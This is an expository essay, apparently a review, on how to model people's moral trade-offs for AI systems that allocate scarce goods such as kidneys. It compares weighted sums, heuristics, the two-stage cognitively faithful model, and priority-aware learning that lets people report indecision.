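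Dominance also helped settle a public dispute that Dawes describes. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. The weighted sum worked here even though it didn't represent how anybody thought. Dominance helped because all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any reasonable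 set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

### Trading soldiers against civilians

These results suggest that a weighted sum will usually predict well even if people take shortcuts. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, make the stronger claim that people's moral intuitions actually weigh one value against another. They gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma about a war whose winner is already certain. The winning country can fight on with conventional weapons, bomb civilians, or do some of each. Fighting on kills soldiers, while bombing ends the war sooner and saves more soldiers than it kills civilians. Participants said what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, and then again after one fact had changed, such as whether the soldiers had volunteered.

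Most moral dilemmas in psychology allow only two extreme choices, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or letting five others die. The war dilemma allowed compromises in 15 of its 21 scenarios, and 71 per cent of participants chose at least one. A lexicographic rule that puts civilians first would never lead to a compromise, because it spares every civilian however many soldiers die. Only 367 people, or 21 per cent, gave the same extreme answer every time.

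The compromises were also consistent with one another. Guzmán and colleagues tested this with the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which comes from economics. Two choices conflict if a person picks one outcome over another and later picks the second when the first is still available. The axiom also rules out conflicts across longer chains of choices. Over 21 scenarios a person could commit up to 152 violations, and simulated people answering at random typically committed 61. In the version where both soldiers and civilians were unwilling participants in the war, 71 per cent of the real participants committed none. Among those who compromised, 59 per cent committed none and 92 per cent committed at most seven.

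This is good evidence against a strict ranking of the two values, but also evidence against a plain weighted sum. In the scenario with six million soldiers at risk, every civilian killed saves two soldiers, so three million civilian deaths would save all the soldiers. With both counts in millions, a sum such as 0.61 × (civilians spared) + 0.39 × (soldiers saved) gives 1.83 for sparing every civilian, 2.34 for saving every soldier, and something in between for every compromise. Whatever the weights, a compromise never scores higher than both extremes under a plain sum.

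Guzmán and colleagues therefore fitted a curved function to the participants' average answers. With their estimates rounded slightly, it is

rightness = √(0.61 × civilians spared) + √(0.39 × soldiers saved).

Each further life saved in a group adds a little less than the one before. In the same scenario, sparing one million civilians and saving four million soldiers scores 2.03, compared with 1.35 for sparing all the civilians and 1.53 for saving all the soldiers. The score is still a weighted sum, but of the square roots of the numbers in the question. The weights also depended on the story. The share for civilians rose from 0.61 to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. A model fitted to one story would mispredict the others unless it included willingness as a feature.

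Guzmán and colleagues go further and infer a mental system that assigns a level of rightness to each possible outcome and finds the highest. They argue that heuristics could not produce consistent compromises, because a person would have to check each answer against all the earlier ones. A simple counterexample is someone who always goes halfway, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. Apart from rounding, this person never violates the axiom, because these choices maximize the product of the two numbers. Going halfway is close to Gigerenzer's rule of dividing a resource equally and requires no memory of earlier answers.

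The average answers don't fit this rule, since participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But those averages could come from a mix of people who always go halfway and people who switch between the extremes. Hoffman's caution also applies here. Consistent answers show that a formula can represent a person's judgments, but many procedures could produce the same answers.

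In the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, an emotional alarm against doing harm competes with slower reasoning about consequences. Greene objected that his theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that it may allow them but does not explain why they are consistent. That is a fair objection, but a simple rule like going halfway can explain the consistency as well as a maximizing system can.

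The task stated the exchange rate between lives, which may also have encouraged people to weigh them. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that real dilemmas rarely come with such clear numbers. A patient's file, for example, would not give Ruth a rate for converting years of waiting into years of life. The paper also argues that people who recognize a decision as moral generally avoid trade-offs.

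### The Moral Machine

The largest early attempt to fit weights to moral choices used the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Richard Kim and colleagues described each group of potential victims by features such as age and number, and estimated a separate set of weights for each visitor. Each visitor answered only a few dilemmas, so to compensate, the model assumed that individual weights vary around those of a wider group.

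Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a weighted model to each of 1.3 million visitors in the same year, then averaged the models into one that could decide new dilemmas on everyone's behalf. Neither project tried to find out which victims people looked at first or when they stopped looking. This may hardly matter for a collective decision, because averaging removes individual shortcuts.

In 2020 Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used the same data to find out what a simple model was missing. Many of the choices that the simple model got most wrong were just noise, so the researchers trained a neural network on a large number of the decisions and compared its predictions with the simple model's. Where the two sets of predictions differed, the simple model was probably missing a real pattern. They then added features and combinations of features to the simple model to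 capture these patterns.

Their approach makes the weighted-sum view easier to defend, because better features can repair a sum that fails. It also makes the view harder to refute, because a weighted sum that includes enough combinations of its features can reproduce any rule, including take-the-best. The claim that a weighted sum is enough therefore means little unless the features are fixed beforehand.

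### Prediction without explanation

The usual objection to all these models is that they predict choices without explaining them. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) agree that science needs both prediction and explanation, but argue that an explanation can be much harder to compute than a prediction, even when the person follows a simple rule.

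One of their examples is close to tallying. Suppose a person approves an option if it has at least a certain number of good features, but counts only some of the features on offer. A researcher wants to learn from the person's decisions which features count. Weights of 1 for the counted features and 0 for the rest would show this directly, but finding them is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If the weights can be any numbers, standard methods quickly find a set that fits the data, and with enough data that set predicts new decisions as accurately as anyone likes. But those weights may be numbers such as 0.7, 2.3 and −0.1, which may not reveal which features the person counted.

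Reichman and colleagues conclude that it can be intractable to turn an accurate model into an interpretable one of a chosen form. This is the best defence for stopping at a weighted sum, but it gives no reason to prefer a weighted sum to other predictive models. They also expect more complex models to predict better as data sets grow. A researcher with Ruth's forty answers might predict best with four weights, while one with ten million answers from the Moral Machine might predict better with a neural network.

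Their hardness result also concerns the worst cases of large problems. With 60 features, a rule could use any of more than a billion billion selections. Ruth's four cues allow only 16 selections and 24 orders, and a laptop could test every one against her choices in well under a second. Computing time is therefore no reason to ignore the steps in a study as small as the kidney experiments. The harder problem is that several of those rules may fit her choices equally well.

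## The view that the model must follow the person's own steps

One participant in the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues distrusted AI systems because "they don't think like me". A weighted sum could predict all of this person's choices, and the complaint would still be fair if the person reached them by different steps. Cousins and colleagues want a model that follows the same steps as the person, which they call cognitively faithful, and they try to learn it from pairwise comparisons alone.

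### Editing, then comparing

Their model has two stages. In the first, which they call editing, the person simplifies or reshapes each feature of each patient. The person might reduce the number of dependents to "none or any", ignore criminal records altogether, or count each further year of life for less than the one before. In the second, the person compares the edited features and picks a patient. The comparison could be a tally, a Bradley-Terry model, or a rule that decides by the most prominent feature on which the edited patients differ. The researcher chooses the comparison rule in advance and learns the editing from the person's choices.

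A person may edit one feature differently depending on another, which Cousins and colleagues call the context. For example, two interviewees said that child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which makes young children more likely. A plain weighted sum gives dependents the same weight for every patient.

The weighted sum is a special case of this model, in which editing only multiplies each feature by a number. With Ruth's yes-or-no cues, editing can't do anything else, because only the gap between her scores for "yes" and "no" affects her choice, and that gap is a weight. If the comparison stage adds up the scores and there is no context feature, the two-stage model of Ruth is a weighted sum. Under those conditions, a two-stage model can differ from a weighted sum only if a feature has three or more levels.

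### Five axioms and a theorem

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms about the probability of choosing one patient over another.

1. *Complementarity.* The probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over A add up to 1, so it doesn't matter which patient comes first on the screen.
2. *Weak transitivity.* The probabilities for A against B and for B against C are enough to work out the probability for A against C, by one continuous formula that holds for all patients.
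3. *Codomain span.* For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient against whom the first has exactly that probability of being the choice.
4. *Noninteractive compositionality.* Suppose two features of a patient change. The probability of choosing the original patient over the one with both changes follows from the probabilities for each change alone.
5. *Conditionally interactive compositionality.* The fourth axiom holds for all features except a few context features, which can alter how the others count.

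The theorem says that anyone who satisfies the first three axioms chooses as if each patient had a single score s, with

P(choose X over Y) = σ(s(X) − s(Y)),

where σ is a smooth S-shaped curve. The fourth axiom splits the score into a sum with one term for each feature,

s(X) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d),

where x₁ is the patient's value on the first feature and h₁ is the editing rule for it. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, each editing rule can also depend on the context features.

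The proof builds any probability from many small steps, each a choice that the person makes only slightly more than half the time, and shows that the order of the steps does not matter. Preferences therefore add up along a chain. If σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply. Someone who chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1 (75 per cent) and B over C with odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) must choose A over C with odds of 12 to 1 (92 per cent).

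Weak transitivity and codomain span impose most of the restrictions on the model. With complementarity alone, we can still write any set of choice probabilities as a function of score differences, but only by choosing scores so that each difference identifies one pair. If four patients have the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, no two pairs have the same difference, so the function can look up the probability for each pair. Cousins and colleagues use this construction in their proof and point out that the resulting preferences may not be transitive.

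Codomain span is a demanding assumption because it requires any one patient's probabilities against the others to cover every value between 0 and 1. One of the two kidney studies analysed has four features with three levels each, which makes 81 kinds of patient, so any one patient can have at most 81 different probabilities. The axiom could hold only if the features were continuous and the scores had no upper or lower limit. A person who turned all four features into yes-or-no cues would violate it even then, because only 16 kinds of patient would remain after editing. The formula might still describe this person's choices, but the axioms no longer prove that it must, even though the theory is meant to cover people who use thresholds.

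Cousins and colleagues stress that weak transitivity alone does not assume an overall ranking of the options. But the first three axioms together imply one. Giving every patient a score rules out a tendency to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, though Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose this way.

The axioms also exclude take-the-best, even though it never produces a circle. When Ruth uses it on A, B and C from her table, she always chooses A and C over B, because B has no dependents, and always chooses A over C, because A has waited longer. For A over C, the formula in the second axiom has to combine 1 (A over B) with 0 (B over C) and give 1. For C over A, it has to combine 1 (C over B) with 0 (B over A) and give 0. No formula can give both results from the same inputs. The problem remains if Ruth departs from her rule in 5 per cent of choices, whatever the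 pair, because the formula then has to turn 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.95 in one case and 0.05 in the other.

The model can approach take-the-best but never match it exactly. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the logistic curve gives Ruth a 73 per cent chance of choosing C over D. Multiplying the weights by five raises this to 99.3 per cent. Larger multiples bring it arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, but they also make slips almost impossible.

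### The kidney choices

The real choices come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Study One had 30 participants and Study Two had 82, all recruited online through Prolific. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Study One described patients by child dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and serious crimes committed. Study Two used elderly dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant and obesity.

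Most pairs combined feature values at random. Two pairs in each session checked attention by including a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. Six pairs appeared in every session, and people did not always answer them the same way. Cousins and colleagues excluded the repeated pairs and any session in which the participant failed an attention check. This left 15 people in Study One, with about 383 choices each, and 40 people in Study Two, with about 330 each.

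They also programmed five simulated decision-makers, whose rules are known exactly, and had each of them choose between 1,000 pairs of patients:

- DM1 gives a point to the patient who gains more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference in points.
- DM2 is lexicographic. It prefers a patient with dependents, then the one who gains more years, then the one who has waited longer.
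- DM3 adds up the number of dependents, a point for waiting at least five years, and the logarithm of the years gained, rounded down.
- DM4 is also lexicographic and starts with the rounded logarithm of years gained, followed by dependents and waiting time. If the logarithm is the natural one, any gain from 8 to 20 years counts the same.
- DM5 tallies how many features favour each patient.

Except in DM1's case, chance enters only to break ties.

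Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person and each simulated decision-maker, using a random 70 per cent of the choices, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this twenty times. Editing could change how much each increase in a feature counted, but not the direction in which it counted. For example, a second dependent could count for less than the first, but couldn't count against a patient if the first had counted in their favour. They allowed one context feature for each real person and none for the simulated decision-makers. The comparison stage always added up the edited features.

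The table gives the average percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, fitted to probabilities | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Two-stage model, fitted to the choices only | 90 | 89 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Generalized additive model | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
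| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for the scores | 90 | 78 | 77 |
| Drift diffusion, which also uses response times | 89 | 88 | – |

Logistic regression on the differences between two patients is the plain weighted sum with a Bradley-Terry curve, so it is the most important comparison here. It is as accurate as the two-stage model in Study One and one percentage point less accurate in Study Two. Each person's test set was 30 per cent of 330 choices, or 99, so that point is about one choice per person. Accuracy in Study Two also varied by about five points around the average for both models. For real people, learning how they edit each feature barely improved prediction.

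This doesn't show that the participants added up unedited features. For many pairs, the choice can't show whether they edited the features first. If every level is equally likely, one patient dominates the other in 37 per cent of random Study One pairs, and in those pairs the two-stage model and a weighted sum predict the same choice. In other pairs, participants may apply a threshold, but its effect may be too small to change the choice.

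The gain on the simulated decision-makers, from 85 to 89 per cent, is larger. But a generalized additive model, an older statistical method that also learns a curve for each feature, reached 88 per cent, so most of the advantage over the weighted sum may come from allowing curves. The two-stage model did much better than the additive model on real people, perhaps because its curves are less able to fit noise. When Cousins and colleagues varied the number of choices used for fitting from 10 to 100, the two-stage model also needed fewer choices than the other models to reach high accuracy, most clearly for the simulated decision-makers. That would be useful if Ruth had time for only a few dozen questions.

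### The dependents of participant P4

Because accuracy on real choices differs so little, the case for the model depends on what people can learn from reading it. Cousins and colleagues illustrate this with P4, a participant in Study One. In the fitted model, dependents and drinking matter most to P4, and past crimes hardly matter. Going from no dependents to one makes a much bigger difference than going from one to two, so P4 treats dependents almost as "none or any". Decades of life gained count only for patients without dependents.

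An example with invented scores shows why a weighted sum would miss the threshold. Suppose P4 gives a patient 0 points for no dependents, 2 for one and 2.2 for two, and subtracts 1 point for two drinks a day. A patient with one dependent who doesn't drink scores 2, and a patient with two dependents who has two drinks a day scores 1.2, so P4 chooses the first. A weighted sum has to give each additional dependent the same value. If that value is 1.1 points, the first patient scores 1.1 and the second still scores 1.2, so the sum wrongly predicts that P4 will choose the second. The sum values the second dependent at more than five times the 0.2 points P4 gives it.

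Logistic regression showed that P4 cared mainly about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes, but it could not show the threshold or the dependence on context. A decision tree captured the threshold and the context effect but not P4's indifference to past crimes. The two-stage model predicted 78 per cent of P4's test choices, compared with 76 per cent for logistic regression and 70 per cent for the tree.

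The lead over logistic regression is about two choices in a test set of average size, and the results varied by four or five percentage points from one random split to the next. P4 was also much harder to predict than the average participant. More than a fifth of P4's choices went against the model's predictions, because of slips, changes of mind or rules that the model can't express. Cousins and colleagues don't compare the fitted curves with any account from P4 of how they decided, and they say that user studies are needed to find out whether people understand and trust these models.

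P4's pattern also differs from take-the-best, under which decades of life could still break a tie between two patients who both had dependents. In P4's model, decades of life stop counting once a patient has dependents.

### Steps that the model leaves out

There is no need to ask simulated decision-makers how they decide, because their rules are known. DM1's fitted curves rise at the first dependent and again at six years of waiting, which matches its rule. The model predicted 76 per cent of DM1's choices, compared with 74 per cent for logistic regression and 68 per cent for a decision tree. Even someone who knew the rule exactly would often mispredict DM1's choices, because the noise reverses 16 per cent of choices with a one-point difference and makes every tie a coin toss.

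Success with these simulations shows that the method can find certain shortcuts when they are there, but not that people use them. The rules come from what interviewees said about their own decisions, and largely the same researchers then designed a model with thresholds in mind. If interviewees describe their decisions wrongly, the simulated decision-makers follow the wrong rules, and the model still counts as successful when it recovers them.

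The two-stage model predicted both lexicographic decision-makers, DM2 and DM4, better than logistic regression and a neural network did. But its comparison stage adds up scores, so it can match their choices only if the scores fall steeply from one feature to the next, as a weighted sum matches Ruth's take-the-best. It can learn that DM2 treats dependents as "none or any", but it contains no stopping rule. Cousins and colleagues list the prominent-feature rule as a possible comparison stage but didn't fit a model with it.

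Only three interviewees treated dependents as "none or any", but seven set aside differences between two patients that they thought too small to matter. The model also can't express this, because it edits each patient separately. Suppose someone ignores a difference of two years on the waiting list but counts a difference of six. In Study Two, patients had waited one, three, five or seven years. If one and three years make no difference to the choice, they must have the same score, and so must three and five, and five and seven. One and seven years then have the same score too, so the model gives no weight to the six-year difference that this person counts. Another interviewee gave the waiting list more weight when the patients were close on other features. The model can't express that either, because its context is a feature of one patient and not a comparison between two.

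The same limit applies to DM5's tally, which gives one point to whichever patient gains more years of life, however large the gap. If each patient's gain had its own score, the difference between the scores for 20 and 5 years would have to equal the difference between 20 and 10 plus the difference between 10 and 5. That would make two points, but DM5 gives only one. This may be why DM5 is the only simulated decision-maker for which the two-stage model did not beat logistic regression and the neural network. DM1 awards its point for years of life in the same way, so the model can also only approximate that part of DM1's rule.

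Cousins and colleagues could reply that they never meant to copy every habit. They say that their axioms describe an ideal process, the one a person would prefer to follow without internal or external constraints. They also ask whether ruling out deviations aligns an AI system with the person's actual process or with an idealized version of it, which may require different models. If ignoring a two-year difference is a lapse, a model of the ideal should leave it out. But the interviewees who did this gave it as a reason for their choice, and the choices alone don't show whether they would want to give it up.

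### Who wants a model that reasons as they do

The wider case for following a person's steps is about trust. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many people, especially when the stakes are high, want an AI system that reasons as they would with enough time and information and can truthfully explain its reasoning. Five of the six authors also worked on the two-stage model. One of their examples is a doctor whose hospital requires AI to allocate kidneys on her behalf. She can have a system that decides as she would when calm and rested, or one that makes similar decisions by a method she understands but finds foreign. They argue that some people may refuse to delegate such decisions to any system but the first kind, though they don't claim it is always better.

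They give two main reasons. The first is that people should find it easier to understand an explanation that resembles their own thinking, and so to notice when it goes wrong. They admit that nobody has tested this directly, though they cite a study in which dermatologists trusted a diagnostic system more when its explanations overlapped with theirs. The second reason is specific to ethics. Someone who hands over a moral decision may want the system to act for what they consider the right reasons, and predicting their choice correctly doesn't guarantee that.

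According to Keswani and colleagues, current methods fail in two ways. Nobody can check the explanations given by neural networks, including large language models, against what the networks computed. Weighted sums can be inspected, but they may not resemble how anyone decides. The two-stage model avoids the first problem completely, because its curves are the whole computation. It only partly avoids the second, because it still adds up features even when the person it models doesn't decide that way.

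Some critics hold that a model should be trusted for its performance, whatever process it uses. In kidney allocation, though, the researchers can measure performance only by agreement with the person's own choices, and the weighted sum and the two-stage model are practically equal on that measure. The two-stage model also predicted real choices at least as well as every rival, which is good evidence against the objection that imitating human reasoning must reduce accuracy.

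Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans about their preferences among three equally accurate kinds of AI system, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. The first kind could not explain its decisions. The second explained them truthfully but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third explained them truthfully and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". When asked, 86.6 per cent said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third kind, but this is a low bar because any situation would count. A statistically significant majority preferred it for 5 of 16 specific uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. More people favoured the second kind for detecting credit card fraud or fixing software.

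These answers show a preference for human-like reasoning in general, because a thoughtful, informed person is not necessarily the participant. Later questions about kidney allocation and driverless cars addressed participants' own reasoning more directly. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the system decide much as they themselves would with enough time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. When participants ranked six systems, they usually placed one that reasoned as they would want to, but that they could not modify, above one that they could modify but that reasoned differently. Both systems were easy to understand and equally accurate, so this ranking is the survey's best evidence that people value similar reasoning for its own sake.

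Other answers were less favourable. Participants rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust when stakes were low and when they were high. The rating for similarity to their own way of deciding rose by 0.37 points from low to high stakes, the smallest increase of the five. Clear explanations rose by 0.80, and correction of the participant's own errors and biases rose by 0.76. People who want their biases corrected don't want all of their steps copied. The survey is also hard to apply to shortcuts because it used the phrase "with enough time and information". Ruth may stop at dependents because she has forty files to read before lunch, and she might weigh everything if she had a free afternoon.

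Nobody has tested the two-stage model on users, but Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas ran a comparable test with a different model in *From Weights to Words* (2026). They had a language model list reasons for choosing either side of many dilemmas and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as a preference for keeping matters private. They then estimated how much each participant cared about each dimension. After every choice, participants saw in plain words what the model would infer about them, and could correct it. These corrections improved predictions of new choices in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, and participants preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves.

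This supports the belief that people can use and improve a model they can read. It supports faithfulness less strongly, because the underlying model is an ordinary weighted sum of the ten dimensions, and Wojtowicz and colleagues got those benefits without reproducing anyone's steps. A hospital that wanted Ruth to check and correct a model of her choices could start with a weighted sum and a clear description of what it had inferred.

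## The view that people must also be asked for their priorities

A model could predict every choice Ruth makes between two patients and still allocate kidneys in a way she would object to. She might care about the pattern the decisions form together, such as how often each part of the city loses out, and she can't express that by choosing between two patients. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) propose that researchers ask people directly for their priorities and use those priorities to interpret their choices.

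For Flanigan and Si, a decision rule is a complete plan that settles every case a system might face, and a priority ranks whole rules by a single standard. Their examples of priorities are saving as many people as possible, saving members of one's own family, and keeping harm from falling disproportionately on protected groups. One person can hold several priorities with different weights, which Flanigan and Si call internal pluralism.

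Some priorities can be applied to each case separately. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible can pick the larger group every time, whatever happens in other cases. Flanigan and Si call a priority inseparable if the better choice in one case depends on what the decision rule chooses in other cases. They prove that models which give every option a score, including the Bradley-Terry model, fit a person if and only if all of that person's priorities are separable and the person is never undecided.

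### Equal shares, one pair at a time

Flanigan and Si's worked example has two recipients and two goods. Suppose a hospital expects two kidneys, and each time it must choose between a patient from the north of the city and one from the south. The patient who misses out suffers the harm, and Ruth wants each district to bear half of it. Flanigan and Si would score a rule by how far it departs from her target:

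score = −(north's share of harm − ½)² − (south's share of harm − ½)².

One kidney for each district scores 0. Two kidneys for the same district score −¼ − ¼ = −½.

Now a researcher asks Ruth about the first kidney alone. Choosing the northern patient raises the score by ½ if the second kidney is going to the south, and lowers it by ½ if the second is going to the north. The researcher doesn't tell her where the second is going, so her wish for equal shares gives her no reason to pick either patient. Any other priority she holds, however weak, will decide her answer.

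Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly inseparable, because its possible gains and losses are the same size and equally numerous. They prove that it can't be detected from pairwise choices. If a person gives equal standing to everything the rule might do elsewhere, the priority supports both options equally, so the person answers like someone without it, apart from the amount of noise. Even with unlimited data, a researcher couldn't tell whether the priority had no weight or nearly all of it. If equal shares made up nine-tenths of what Ruth cared about, the remaining tenth would drive her answers, and she would look like an inconsistent person with no interest in equal shares.

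This can lead to a very bad rule. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person divides two goods between a relative and a stranger. Say the person puts a weight of 0.9 on nobody getting too little and 0.1 on favouring family. Giving each recipient one good is worth 0.95 to them, giving both to the relative is worth 0.1, and giving both to the stranger is worth 0. A model fitted to the person's pairwise answers would detect only the preference for family and give both goods to the relative.

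A slightly uneven target does affect choices, but in a way that can mislead a model fitted to them. Suppose Ruth thinks the north should bear 45 per cent of the harm and the south 55. Choosing the northern patient now gains 0.6 if the other kidney goes south and loses 0.4 if it goes north. If she averages the two, she favours the north in both choices. The fitted model then gives both kidneys to the north, which scores −0.405 by her standard, while one kidney each would have scored −0.005.

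These examples are tiny, and Flanigan and Si show only that natural priorities can be perfectly inseparable, not that they usually are. But the same cancellation occurs with more than two kidneys as long as every decision is between one northern and one southern patient and the target is an even split, because swapping north and south in all the other decisions turns each possible gain into an equal loss. Dividing a resource equally is also one of Gigerenzer's four general heuristics, so pairwise choices may not reveal even a very simple rule when the resource comes in whole kidneys.

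The assumption that people give equal standing to every possible background is more doubtful. Ruth may favour the south because she knows the north has received most of the kidneys so far. Her priority would then affect her answers, but a model that learned "prefer the south" would still rank the south first after the shares had evened out. She might also keep count during the experiment and alternate between districts. That pattern would appear only in the order of her answers, which the standard models don't use.

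### When people have no clear answer

Priorities can conflict even when they are separable. Flanigan and Si's example of conflict is a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or a thousand strangers. They distinguish this from indifference, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. To represent the difference, they add up the support for each option separately. If the total across both options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the gap between the options is too small a fraction of it, the person is in conflict.

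Ruth's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Suppose both thresholds are 0.25, as in one set of Flanigan and Si's simulations. Ruth has a clear preference between A and B, because A has support of 0.7 and B has 0.2. She is in conflict between C, with 0.4, and D, with 0.6, because the gap is only 0.2 but the total is 1. If two patients differed only in their criminal records, the total would be 0.1 and she would be indifferent. A weighted sum keeps only the gap, so it treats a choice between two identical patients as a coin toss, just like a choice with strong and equal support on both sides. Someone who used take-the-best on C and D would stop at dependents and might never notice a conflict.

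Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain ten years and a patient without dependents who would gain twenty, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Each of the twenty participants talked through three choices. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs in at least two choices. But the signs included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use to state a preference politely. Better evidence comes from a 2021 study by Duncan McElfresh and colleagues, in which participants often chose "undecided" when kidney comparisons offered that option.

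Most experiments don't let people say they are undecided, so undecided people still have to choose an answer. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who each gave different weights to five features of candidates for a benefit. A learning program chose informative pairs of candidates and estimated the weights from the answers, assuming that they followed the Bradley-Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they followed one of three rules: toss a coin, go by the most important priority that clearly favoured one candidate, or pick the candidate most like themselves.

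For each of the three, the error in the estimated weights was between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The table shows the resulting loss when the program used its estimates to choose among five candidates. The average loss is a percentage of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a percentage of the largest possible difference.

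| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The small average losses fit Dawes's finding that roughly correct weights usually predict well. The worst cases are more worrying for a hospital, since the program's good average doesn't help a patient who misses out on a kidney because of a modelling error.

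The second rule is a lexicographic shortcut that people use only when they are stuck. Ruth's weights favour D over C, but if the conflict made her fall back on dependents, she would choose C. In the simulations this habit led the program to overestimate the most important weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. So when one consideration dominates a fitted model, the person may rank it that high, or may weigh everything and use it to break deadlocks.

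Flanigan and Si assume that the shortcut is a way of answering and not part of the person's values, and they admit that this assumption is not neutral. It would misdescribe someone with a protected value, and their model has no separate category for trade-offs that a person considers forbidden.

### Letting people report indecision

An "undecided" button would stop people from inventing answers and would also give the researcher information. Suppose the weights add up to 1, Ruth answers without noise, and the researcher knows her conflict threshold is 0.25. If she reports a conflict between C and D, the weight of dependents must be between 0.375 and 0.625. If she had to choose and picked D, the researcher would learn only that this weight was below 0.5.

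Flanigan and Si measured this advantage by summing the errors in all five weights, for a maximum total of 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used reports of indecision brought the total error below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. A program that discarded the undecided answers still had an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. With forced choices the error was 0.16, even though those simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The reports therefore helped by adding information, not only by avoiding distorted answers.

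A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. The program also learned nearly as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds itself. Forced choices worked better only at the most extreme setting, where the simulated people were undecided so often that their reports gave little information.

Flanigan and Si note that some real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding, which would lead the program to wrongly estimate that their priorities were evenly balanced. The gain might also be smaller if the researcher picked pairs at random, because the program selected pairs on which indecision would be informative.

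### The same verdicts for different reasons

Reports of indecision help a researcher estimate the weights of known considerations, but not identify which considerations to include. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain a person's choices by which properties of the options the person cares about and how the person ranks combinations of those properties. In one example, Pauline is a dinner guest who prefers large fruit but politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. Bonnie, who takes the largest fruit, takes the banana.

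Pauline's politeness never shows if the basket holds only two fruits. If both are apples, neither is the last apple, so she takes the larger. If they are an apple and a banana, each is the last of its kind, so she again takes the larger. An experimenter who offered only pairs would wrongly conclude that Pauline and Bonnie follow the same rule, and would need to offer bigger baskets to see the difference.

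Some differences don't show in any choice. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) describes moral theories by the same two parts, the properties that matter and how they are weighed, and shows that different pairs of parts can yield the same verdicts. Its example is ethical egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own interests. In one version, the relevant properties vary from person to person, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's welfare matters when Ben chooses. In another, a single standard applies to everybody, which is the chooser's own welfare. Both versions rank more welfare above less and always agree on what Ann and Ben should do.

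The philosopher James Dreier thinks that if two theories agree on every verdict, it matters little which one we accept. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should want a theory to get the reasons right as well as the verdicts. For a system that only allocates kidneys, Dreier's view seems correct as long as the theories agree on every case. Often they agree only on the cases in the experiment, as with the interviewees who valued waiting time for different reasons.

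Dietrich and List show that if a theorist may use any property, including "being this option in this situation", the two-part structure can reproduce any set of verdicts and therefore explains nothing. Someone has to decide beforehand which properties are serious candidates.

### Asking first, then comparing

Flanigan and Si want the person to make that decision. In their method, priority-aware learning, the researcher first asks people to describe in their own words how a decision rule should and should not behave. The researcher turns each stated priority into a formula that scores whole rules, as in the example of the two districts. People then answer the pairwise comparisons and can report that they are undecided. The researcher asks for the reasons behind their answers, adds any new priorities to the list, and reinterprets the earlier answers using the longer list.

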